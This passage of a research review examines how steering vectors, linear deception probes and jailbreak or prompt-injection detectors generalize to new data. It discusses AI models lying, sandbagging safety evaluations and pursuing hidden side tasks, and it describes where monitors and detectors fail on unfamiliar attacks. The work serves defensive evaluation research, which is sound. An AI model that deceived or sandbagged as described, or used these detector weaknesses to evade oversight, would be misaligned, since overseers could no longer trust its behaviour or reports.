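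The answer format explains some of the variation. Tan and colleagues randomly assigned the intended answer to (A) or (B) so that the vector would not simply encode a letter. Some vectors still worked much better when the intended answer was (A), and others when it was (B). Yes-or-no questions had a similar bias. These biases accounted for a large part of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

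When Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the datasets where steering worked worst, the same layer came out best for almost all of them, so a poor choice of layer does not seem to be the cause. Datasets where steering worked well in one model also tended to be those where it worked well in the other (rank correlation 0.77), which suggests that much depends on the examples. In a thesis, Braun (2026) found that steering is more reliable when the activation differences of the individual pairs point in similar directions. Researchers can check this on the derivation data before they run any tests.

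Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors after adding instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as telling the model that it believes humans are not watching it. The questions still came from the same datasets, so the source changed only mildly. The rank correlation between steerability in the original setting and under the changed prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. A vector that works in its original setting will therefore usually have some effect under a changed prompt.

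As with the ImageNet rankings, the order can stay stable while scores fall overall, and the vectors did lose some of their effect on average, especially in Qwen. The more the added instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour, the less well the vectors tended to carry over, though this relation was weak (rank correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). The relation matters because people often want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not normally show.

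### New questions and new tasks

Hao and colleagues derived steering vectors from the same collection of model-written questions, and steering worked on held-out questions from that collection. They then wrote 540 new questions about nine behaviours. Half offered a choice between two options, and half were open-ended, such as whether leaders in a crisis should centralise decisions or rely on their team. The vectors made no obvious difference on the new questions, though there was a slight upward trend at low strengths, which they describe as possibly "a faint signal".

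The scoring changed along with the questions, which may account for some of the apparent collapse between the same-source and new-source tests. On the original questions, Hao and colleagues counted how often the model chose the matching answer. On the new questions, Llama 3 70B rated each reply for behaviour and for coherence, and the score was the product of the two ratings. Strong steering makes replies less coherent, so the product can fall even while the behaviour increases.

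The new results are also averages over all nine behaviours. On the original questions, the peak effect had varied between behaviours with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so an average could hide a few vectors that still worked. The result is a good reason to doubt that success on lettered questions carries over to realistic ones, but we can't tell from it how much of the loss came from the new questions and how much from the new scoring.

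In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) took vectors built on short questions and applied them to longer writing tasks. They used the persona-vector procedure to derive vectors for writing preferences such as rhyme, formal tone and emphasis in capitals, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. To tune each vector, they tried two layers and strengths from 1 to 5, then finer steps around the best strength. They kept the setting that produced the strongest trait among those whose replies averaged at least 75 out of 100 for coherence.

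Subbiah and colleagues rated each setting on only five questions, sampled from those they had used to extract the vector. If ratings vary by 20 points from one question to the next, the selection formula implies that the best of ten equally good settings will look about 14 points better than it is. The researchers then scored the tuned vectors with the same judge and the same kind of questions. They present this same-data test as the best case.

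Subbiah and colleagues then used the vectors in 125 summarisation tasks and 100 email-writing tasks. Some traits became much weaker. Writing in the second person and using headers transferred poorly in both models, but the style of a tweet became stronger in both. Selection on the extraction questions can explain drops but not rises, so the task must also affect how well a vector works. They suggest that summaries had more of the large drops because summaries are normally impersonal, so a marked style is unnatural in them.

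The judge changed here too, from GPT-4.1 mini on a 0–100 scale to GPT-4o on a scale of −2 to 2, so part of the gap for each trait may come from differences between the judges.

Subbiah and colleagues also found a large loss with the same questions and judge. Applying two vectors at once on the extraction questions lowered the average trait rating by 16 to 40 points compared with applying one at a time, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. A developer who wants a model to be both formal and concise could see this loss even on prompts like those used to extract the vectors.

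Deliberate rewording can weaken steering even more. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) searched for small changes of wording that defeat steering. These changes reduced the share of inputs that moved in the intended direction by up to 64 percentage points, which is a worst case and not an estimate for ordinary prompts.

### New questions in an old format

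A vector can also pass a careful test on new questions for the wrong reason. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a particular setting as taboo, normal or expected. They derived vectors from questions in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Each vector was meant to move the model's answer from one label (the source) to another (the target), for example from taboo to expected.

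The researchers split the data so that no combination of setting and behaviour was used both to derive the vectors and to test them, and they fixed the layer and strength in advance. They tested each vector on up to 512 new pairs of items in four models. By the usual standards, this is a clean test on data from the same source as the data used to derive the vectors.

The vectors did well on the test items, but a vector from taboo to expected would do equally well whether it steered the model toward the meaning "expected" or only toward the letter C, which labelled that option. To find out which, Gao and colleagues reassigned the letters on the same items without changing the vectors. If A now means expected and C means normal, a vector that works through meaning should steer the model toward A, and one that works through letters should still steer it toward C.

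The table shows how far steering shifted the models' preference from source to target, measured once by the original letters and once by the current meanings. The figures are changes in log-likelihood, averaged over models and vectors, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Shift by original letter | Shift by current meaning |
|---|---|---|
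| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

The vectors' effects mostly followed the old letters, though probably not entirely. Suppose a vector affected only the letters, raising the target's old letter as much as it lowered the source's and leaving the third unchanged. Its shift by meaning should then average zero over the three possible swaps of two labels. When all three labels move, the shift by meaning should be about minus half the shift by letter, or −1.5. The actual averages were 0.92 and −0.65, both higher than letters alone would produce, which suggests that the vectors also carried some of the intended meaning.

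The letters seem to have entered the vectors because Gao and colleagues read the activations just before the answer, when the model had already seen the options. When they read the activations at the end of the scenario instead, before the options appeared, the letter effect fell by 98%. They also isolated the part of each vector that most directly changes the model's preference between letters. This part made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect. Removing it did not make the vectors follow meaning any better.

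These results don't show that most published vectors work through letters. Gao and colleagues gave each label a fixed letter when deriving the vectors, whereas Tan and colleagues shuffled the letters. The main NormBank tests also used a layer about three quarters of the way through each model. Halfway through, with the vectors scaled to equal length, the shift by meaning was slightly larger than the shift by letter, and layer 13 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B is even earlier.

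The result also varied with the model and the dataset. A larger NormBank test also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. In that test, the old labels had a larger effect than meaning in three of the models, while meaning had the larger effect in Qwen. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the old letters had the larger effect on average, though again not in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, where the labels are bad, ok and good, meaning had the larger effect under all five reassignments. A researcher therefore has to run the check for each vector, but this only requires relabelling the existing test items.

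### Vectors that carry over

Some vectors work well beyond their derivation data. Goyal and Daumé (2026) found that steering against over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests, worked both in and out of distribution. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) showed that a vector optimised on a single example can also work on unseen prompts. Their method adjusts the vector until the model produces the desired output, which seems to be more effective with one example than plain subtraction. When Hao and colleagues subtracted the activations of a single pair of descriptions, the resulting vectors did badly even on the standard multiple-choice questions.

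Open-ended prompts are a harder test for a vector derived from multiple-choice questions, because the model has no answer letters to favour. Gao and colleagues tested Panickssery and colleagues' published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy on such prompts, using the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. Three judge models rated 918 replies, and their ratings agreed closely with human scores on a sample of 180.

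The hallucination vector increased hallucination in both formats. The refusal vector had a large effect on the multiple-choice questions but none that the judges could detect in free writing. Panickssery and colleagues' own ratings of open-ended replies from the 7B model also barely changed, at 4.60, 4.62 and 4.62 for strengths of −1, 0 and 1. The sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophantic answers to the multiple-choice questions but made the written replies clearly more sycophantic, so a test in the original format can also make a vector look less effective than it is.

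## Linear probes

A linear probe's score, unlike a steering vector's, depends directly on how well its direction separates the test examples, so chance features of the data used to derive the direction and quirks of the dataset can both raise the score. Most researchers test on held-out examples, which keeps the chance features from raising it. Scores often fall when probes are tested on another dataset, sometimes from above 0.9 to below 0.5, though a few probes have kept nearly all of their accuracy. Deception probes are a better case to study than probes for jailbreak attempts because several groups have tested theirs on the same datasets.

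### From activations to an alarm

Many deception probes, including those of Bajwa and Poesio, follow the method in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which pairs an instruction to be honest with an instruction to deceive. The researcher inserts each true statement as the model's reply to both instructions, without its last few words, so the reply could still end truthfully or falsely. The two replies contain the same words, so any difference between their activations comes from the instruction.

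At a given layer, each token (a word or part of a word) has its own list of activations, x. The researcher rescales these numbers to have mean 0 and variance 1 and fits a logistic regression, which turns x into an estimated probability of deception:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Fitting means finding the weights w and the constant b that make p high for examples labelled deceptive and low for those labelled honest, usually with a penalty on large weights. To score a new reply, the researcher usually computes w·x + b for every token and takes the average.

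Researchers usually choose the layer by fitting a probe at each one and comparing the probes' AUROC on validation data. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, so it needs no threshold, but a probe used to flag examples needs one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set theirs so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chats unrelated to deception. A threshold that suits one dataset may flag almost everything or nothing in another, so Bajwa and Poesio report AUROC instead of accuracy.

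*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) uses two kinds of threshold. The first flags 1% of replies from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The second flags 1, 5 or 10% of the honest answers in each test dataset. Setting the second kind requires answers from the test dataset already labelled as honest, so the results show what the probe could do after recalibration.

### Why held-out items are easy

In the instructed pairs, every effect of the word "deceptive" on later activations varies with the label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control in which the inserted replies stated no answer, so none was more of a lie than another. Probes could still distinguish which instruction had come before. A same-source test on held-out facts uses the same two instructions, so it can't show whether a probe detects lying or only the instruction to lie.

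Testing a probe on a new topic doesn't always make the test independent of the training data. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on lies about the others. The AUROC was a perfect 1.0 for every pair of subjects. But all the subjects used the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. It leaves a test on another format to future work.

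A probe on a weak model can show whether a dataset's labels can be predicted without knowledge of the subject. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to separate correct from incorrect answers in several question-answering datasets. A probe on GPT-2, a 2019 model with only 124 million parameters, scored 0.977 on HaluEval, a dataset of hallucinated answers, but 0.58 on science questions and 0.55 on common-sense questions. GPT-2 is unlikely to contain much more knowledge about HaluEval's subjects than about the others, so the wording of HaluEval's answers probably reveals which ones are wrong.

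Detectors for hallucinations, where a model makes up information, have had the same problem. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that much of the leading methods' performance on RAGTruth, a popular dataset, came from a spurious correlation. After the researchers controlled for it, those methods did no better than supervised linear probes. Every method they analysed performed close to chance on data from other sources.

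### Choosing the layer

In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) measured how much a probe's score rises when researchers choose its layer on test data. They fitted probes at every stage of six models that process EEG, the electrical activity of the brain recorded from the scalp. They used trained and random-weight versions of each model on three datasets, which gave 36 combinations. For each combination, they compared the best test score at any stage with the test score of the stage that did best on validation data.

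The best test score was higher by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. In nine combinations, a middle stage seemed to beat the last one when they chose it on test data, but did worse than the last one when they chose it on validation data. The size of the difference depended heavily on the dataset:

| Dataset | Test recordings | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA (Alzheimer's disease) | 159 | 0.075 | 0.191 |
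| BCI IV 2a (imagined movement) | 1,152 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Lee2019 (imagined movement) | 2,600 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

APAVA accounts for about three quarters of the total, and its 159 test recordings come from only four people. The difference can never be negative, because no test score can exceed the best one. It can also reflect both luck in the test scores and a poor choice of stage, which a small validation set can cause even without such luck. The 0.034 is therefore a poor guide to the difference a larger test set would give.

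Cho and colleagues looked for a selection effect in language models with nested cross-validation and found almost none. For Qwen2 7B, the nested score was 0.905 and the ordinary one 0.910. For GPT-2 Large, the nested score was higher, at 0.788 against 0.761. However, for the ordinary score they had decided in advance to reduce the activations to eight dimensions, while the nested procedure chose between ten possible numbers of dimensions. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how much picking the best layer by its test score inflates that score.

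That overestimate would probably have been small, though. The language-model study used 817 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. If we treat the answers as independent, an AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.007. By the selection formula, the best of 32 equally good layers would score about 0.015 too high if the layers' errors were independent, and about 0.005 too high if they had a correlation of 0.9. A high correlation is plausible because neighbouring layers tend to produce similar probes. The EEG and language-model results are therefore compatible, and probably differ mainly because of sample size, which was four people in one and 817 questions in the other.

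A researcher who tries dozens of training instruction pairs on the test data and keeps the best can raise a probe's AUROC far more than one who does the same with every layer. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B for *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, varying the layer, the facts, the tokens and the instruction pair. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice between three layers explained 2.7%.

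### From one dataset to another

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues have the best-known positive result. They trained probes on instructed pairs or simple role-play, then tested them on more realistic situations in which Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chats, the probes caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive replies. Because the test data came from a new source, reused or near-identical examples can't explain the result.

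Results on the same datasets were very different in five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes fitted to one dataset (role-play, insider trading or sandbagging) had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out items from that dataset, but averaged 0.468 over the 30 tests on the other two.

That average includes some extreme results. Probes trained on role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, so in all five models they tended to rank the honest answers as more deceptive. The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52. The two datasets also differ in format, with free-form dialogue for role-play and multiple-choice answers for sandbagging. The 70B model wrote all the replies, so these probes measured how a small model processes another model's lies.

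Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play in Llama 3.1 8B, one of those five models. The probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading test and 0.606 on sandbagging. The score of 0.157 for the same model and pair of datasets came from a layer about a quarter of the way through the model, while Yoo and Skapars used a layer about halfway through. Other details may have differed too, but the choice of layer may matter much more for transfer than for held-out items.

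A score far below 0.5 looks stranger than one near 0.5, but simple geometry can produce it. Suppose that the honest and deceptive examples in a new dataset form two bell-shaped clouds with the same spread. Let A be the AUROC of the best linear probe for that dataset. Let c be the cosine of the angle between that probe and the old one, with each direction weighted by how much the activations vary along it. The old probe's score on the new dataset is then

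AUROC = Φ(c · Φ⁻¹(A))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If c is zero, the score is 0.5. If A is 0.99, a c of 0.3 gives 0.76 and a c of −0.3 gives 0.24. When a dataset is very easy to separate, even a slight accidental alignment can therefore move the score far from 0.5 in either direction.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that a measure much like c explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. In Qwen2 7B, Cho and colleagues found that a probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, scored 0.237 on HaluEval, where a probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.984. The formula then gives a c of about −0.33, although they describe the two directions as essentially orthogonal, with an ordinary cosine of only 0.08. Computing c requires a probe trained on the new dataset, so it can help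 explain a failure but not predict one.

A score of 0.5 isn't always the right baseline, because an unrelated direction could score 0.7 by accident on an easily separated dataset. *The Geometry of Lies* therefore compares its scores with those of 1,000 random directions on the same examples.

### Training data, kinds of lie or test sets

The successful and unsuccessful probes differ in several ways at once, but some experiments keep most of these fixed. Natarajan and colleagues applied the original instructed-pair recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten deception datasets, where it averaged 0.689. It scored a near-perfect 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince a user of something. On MASK questions about well-known facts, where the model has a role that gives it a reason to lie, it scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. The model and training data were the same in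 both tests, so the difference came from the choice of test set.

How well probes work depends on the kind of lie, even in the model that gave the best results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used the same Llama 3.3 70B as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as definitions, logic or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the other four and on some of the earlier deception tests. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. Earlier published probes also failed on these lies, so the small size of the other models can't be the whole explanation.

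Chat training seems to be partly responsible for the probes' errors on sycophantic lies. Probes trained on several kinds of truth scored 0.74 on these lies in the 70B model before chat training and 0.62 afterwards.

Some of the low scores depend on what counts as a lie. In another of the paper's datasets, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a true statement counts as the lie because it goes against what the user expects. A probe that tracked truth would get these labels backwards. The truth probe mentioned earlier, with an AUROC of about 0.28, was trained on this dataset and tested on ordinary true and false statements, which helps explain its low score.

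MASK raises a similar problem. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that their baseline probe treated a truthful answer as deceptive when the model's role, such as company spokesperson, called for a lie. *Did you lie?* (2026) raises the further concern that models trained to lie for these tests may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. If so, a probe could score low because the labels are wrong.

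Another possible explanation is that probes learn the wrong thing because researchers write the lies they are trained on. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, using lies that models had produced themselves in 12 settings. In most of these, they asked a question neutrally, then asked it again under pressure and looked for a contradiction. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half the kinds of lie and testing on the other half.

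Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. On new kinds, AUROC stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. Training on one kind of false claim of inability helped detect deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. These detectors were fine-tuned models, not linear probes, but the result counts against the idea that training on realistic lies is enough to make a detector generalize.

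Hopkins and colleagues also had trouble with labels. About a quarter of their labels changed when a stronger model reviewed them, and the researchers say even their best labels are difficult to trust. They report that detectors also failed to carry over between kinds of lie on Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark covering six kinds of scenario.

These comparisons suggest that the choice of test sets and the kinds of lie in them explain much of the disagreement. Training data also matters, but its variety seems to matter more than whether the model produced the lies itself.

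### Repairs and how researchers chose them

The table shows the average AUROC on new datasets before and after several attempts to improve transfer. The last column shows whether the repair was chosen using labelled examples from the test datasets.

| Repair | Before | After | Chosen with test labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on three question datasets (Cho and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.82 | No |
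| Reducing activations to five dimensions (Cho and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.68 | No |
| Instructions matched to each dataset (Natarajan and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Components picked by a language model, insider trading (Yoo and Skapars) | 0.71 | 0.88 | No |
| Components picked by a language model, sandbagging (Yoo and Skapars) | 0.61 | 0.66 | No |
| Components picked by test score, sandbagging (Yoo and Skapars) | 0.61 | 0.83 | Yes |

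Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for particular kinds of deception, such as white lies, concealment or lying under pressure. They ran all the resulting probes on each test dataset and reported the best one, so some of the gain is luck. If the probes' errors were independent, picking the best of 23 equally good probes could add about 0.1 to the score on the smallest dataset, which has 54 replies, and about 0.08 on the MASK questions about well-known facts, which have about 200. The score on those MASK questions rose by 0.323, from 0.374 to 0.697, so most of that increase must be real.

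Even a real increase may be hard to reproduce in use, because someone monitoring a deployed model doesn't have labelled lies to use in choosing the instructions. Natarajan and colleagues also selected a single probe for all ten datasets, using 50 examples from each of three datasets and leaving those examples out of the final test. This probe improved on the baseline less than the matched probes did. Three of the ten test datasets were also the source of the examples used to choose its instructions.

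Yoo and Skapars tried to remove the parts of the probe that had learned about role-play instead of deception. They found the 100 directions along which the role-play activations vary most (their principal components). A language model then read the examples at the two ends of each component, described the contrast between them, and rated how well it should carry over to other situations. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that got the highest rating in both of two runs and trained a new probe on those alone, still using only the role-play data.

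This repair used no labels from the test datasets, so its gains are more convincing than those of the matched instructions. But it helped much less with sandbagging, the hardest of the three tests. For comparison, Yoo and Skapars also chose components by their effect on the AUROC for the target dataset, which raised the sandbagging score to 0.832. They scored this version on held-out items, but they call it an upper bound because they had chosen the components using other items from the same dataset. The result shows that role-play data can yield a direction that works on sandbagging, but not how to find that direction without labels for the sandbagging data.

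Training on more than one dataset produced the largest gain in the table. Cho and colleagues compared probes trained only on TruthfulQA with probes trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth. Across five models with at least a billion parameters, the TruthfulQA probes averaged 0.57 and the three-dataset probes averaged 0.82. Three older GPT-2 models gained between 0.003 and 0.052. Cho and colleagues left HaluEval out of the averages because its questions have a different structure. This makes transfer from TruthfulQA look better than it was, since the probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval.

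*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also reports that a probe trained on all of its domains together scored high on each one. This was a same-source test, because the test items came from those same domains. The result shows that one direction can work across all of these domains, including sycophantic lies, but not that it would work on a domain left out of training.

Training a probe on text in several styles helps it work on new styles. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores collapsed when the style of the text changed. After training on examples in several styles, they averaged between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles they had not seen. The paper also found that probes failed to transfer between domains, so a probe that works on a new style may still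 miss a new kind of lie.

Hopkins and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on more kinds of lie did not improve detection of the kinds left out. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. The strongest evidence that variety does help comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. Most of these transcripts contain a follow-up question, such as whether the assistant answered accurately, and a reply that is true or false given what came before. The label therefore doesn't depend on guessing what a particular model believes, and Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Cleaner labels and a wider range of data may both explain why variety helped in this study but not in the one by Hopkins and colleagues.

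Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task alongside their main one. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything it shouldn't have, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". Their strongest probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena respectively. The best language models that monitored only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. Performance on SHADE-Arena improved with more training data.

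They also tested two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one was lying, and the lie could not be identified from the text alone. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. With a threshold set on the training distribution, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials, so in this case the threshold generalized too.

This is strong evidence that activations contain a signal of deception that works across very different settings. It is weaker evidence for linear probes, because the most powerful of the four designs was a small neural network that reads many tokens and six layers at once. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried three follow-up questions and used different ones for the two benchmarks. For BashArena they chose the most specific, a direct question about a hidden side task, because the others gave false alarms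 in its long episodes. With only three questions and thousands of episodes, luck can't have added much to the score. But the choice depended on knowing what kind of misbehaviour the benchmark contained, which someone monitoring an agent in ordinary use wouldn't know.

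## Jailbreak defences

Many jailbreak defences are classifiers similar to the deception probes, so their scores can drop on new data for the same reasons. A defence also has to block or allow each prompt, so it needs a threshold as well as a good ranking of prompts. Attackers can then change their prompts in response.

### From known attacks to a filter

Developers start with known attack prompts, usually mixed with harmless ones. Some train a classifier, either a small separate model or a probe on a larger model's activations, to label each prompt as an attack or harmless. Others fine-tune a language model, called a guard model, to do the same. Developers can also train the chat model itself to refuse the attack prompts, without using a separate filter.

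Most of these prompts come from public collections. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector for prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in text that a model will read. Protect AI trained the detector on 22 public datasets and on examples the company wrote after reading papers, articles and reports from security competitions. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the training data of its Prompt Guard 2 models as "a large corpus of known vulnerabilities".

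Developers usually test a jailbreak defence on prompts from the same collections they used to build it. They pool several datasets, set aside a random part of the pool and score the defence on that part. This is a same-source test even if no prompt appears twice, and near-copies often make the test even easier.

Classifiers and guard models are easier to score than safety-trained models because they label each prompt. Scoring a safety-trained model requires judging whether its replies are harmful. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked 40 replies that an automatic judge had counted as harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

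### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much detectors' scores depend on training and test prompts coming from the same datasets. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and harmless text such as Enron emails. Fomin ran each prompt through Llama 3.1 8B and fitted a logistic regression to the final layer's activations at the end of the user's message.

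In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the probe's AUC was 0.996. The AUC fell to 0.912 in a leave-one-dataset-out test, where the probe was tested on a dataset it hadn't been trained on. A random harmless prompt therefore outranked a random attack 8.8% of the time instead of 0.4%. The drop was 8.0 points for Gemma 3 27B and 15.4 and 16.5 points for two smaller Qwen 3.5 models.

Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each one with and without its own training data:

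| Dataset | Malicious prompts | Dataset in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little. Large differences are hard to predict. When Fomin left out InjecAgent, a set of injections aimed at AI agents, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the injections and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

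The ranking of prompt injection detectors may depend on the test data, whereas ImageNet classifiers kept almost the same ranking on new images. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several kinds of detector in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* and found that the best one changed from one test setting to another.

Two details of Fomin's method affect the size of the gap. The AUC of 0.912 pools prompts scored by 17 different classifiers, one for each dataset left out (Fomin merged two datasets that shared a format). If some classifiers tend to give higher scores than others, the pooled ranking suffers even when each classifier ranks its own dataset well, so some of the drop may come from this mismatch. Fomin also chose the layer for each of the other models by its accuracy on the left-out datasets. This selection raises the lower of the two scores, so it would make the gap look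 smaller than it is.

### How a classifier learns the dataset

Every Mosscap prompt is malicious and comes with the same instructions, which tell the model to keep a password secret. During training, any activation pattern that those instructions produce therefore predicts "malicious" without error, and the logistic regression gives it a large weight. In ordinary cross-validation, the held-out Mosscap prompts come with the same instructions, so the probe classifies them correctly whether or not it has learned anything about attempts to extract a password. When Fomin leaves Mosscap out of the training data, the probe never learns that weight and can use only what it learned from other attacks.

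The probe can also learn to associate a format with attacks, and so flag harmless text in that format. It flagged 17% of Enron's emails when it had not trained on them, and under 1% when it had. This may be because Enron adds thousands of harmless emails to the training data. Without it, most of the training emails probably come from LLMail and BIPIA, two injection datasets in which at least 95% of the prompts are attacks.

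In 11 of the 17 datasets, all the prompts have the same label. Suppose a classifier could identify each prompt's dataset perfectly but had no information about attacks, and scored each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset. On Fomin's collection, its accuracy would be about 90% and its AUC about 0.97. The real probe's AUC was higher, at 0.996, so it must also have separated attacks from harmless prompts within the mixed datasets. But a classifier could get most of the way from chance to a near-perfect score without learning anything about attacks.

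The datasets are easy to tell apart. A second classifier using the same activations picked the right dataset out of 18 for 89.1% of prompts. It reached 96.6% when it instead used features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero.

It is harder to show that the attack probe relies on this information. In a probe built on the sparse features, Fomin identified 14 features whose weights depended heavily on one dataset. Removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Removing from the raw activations the 16 directions that best distinguished the datasets lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent, so these directions also seem to carry information about attacks. Fomin also tried seven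 standard repairs, the best of which gained 0.7 points.

Recognising which dataset a prompt comes from can't fully explain the drops. Half of Jayavibhav's prompts are malicious, so recognising the dataset doesn't help label them, yet Jayavibhav had the largest drop in the table. Its attacks may share some wording that attacks elsewhere lack. Leaving out a dataset can also remove a whole kind of attack. Without Mosscap, the training data contained no dataset of password extraction, so the probe was tested on an unfamiliar task as well as an unfamiliar format.

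### Leaving out attack types

Fomin also left entire categories of datasets out of the training data. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of harmful requests. The probe's accuracy on them was 71.1% when Fomin left out one at a time and 44.6% when Fomin left out both. A leave-one-dataset-out test is therefore easier when the training data still contain a dataset similar to the missing one. For the other categories, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by at most a further 3.7 points.

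*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) made the same comparison within a single dataset. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts in 16 categories and fine-tuned a small language model to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The model's accuracy was 100.0% in all three runs on a random tenth of the training pool that had been held out. Akhi then tested it on a set where most of the attacks were of three types absent from training. These types change how an instruction is written but not its meaning. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, give or take 3.3 points between runs.

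The random split was very easy because Akhi built the prompts from templates, and 70.1% of the held-out prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. The result on the harder test is also worse than it looks, because a rule that flags every prompt would score 66.0%, the share of test prompts that were malicious.

The size of the drop depends on how many prompts of each type Akhi put in the test. The classifier caught every attack in two of the categories it had trained on, but only 18.2% of the 300 obfuscated prompts, which were one of the new types. Those misses were about four fifths of its errors. The classifier could have scored 90% on a test with a smaller share of obfuscated prompts.

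Adding only 24 examples of two of the missing types to the training data raised accuracy on a related test from 66.7% to 96.5%. Protect AI's detector caught all 300 obfuscated prompts and scored 93.6% overall without any training on Akhi's data, probably because its own training data covered more types of attack. It did worse than Akhi's classifier on the familiar categories, catching about 80% of the attacks. The fall from 100.0% to 75.5% is therefore better evidence of one gap in the training data than of how much detectors in general lose on new attacks.

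### Two large drops

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports one of the largest gaps in performance between public and new prompts. Young tested guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B did best on the public prompts, scoring 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, which is too small to explain a 57-point drop.

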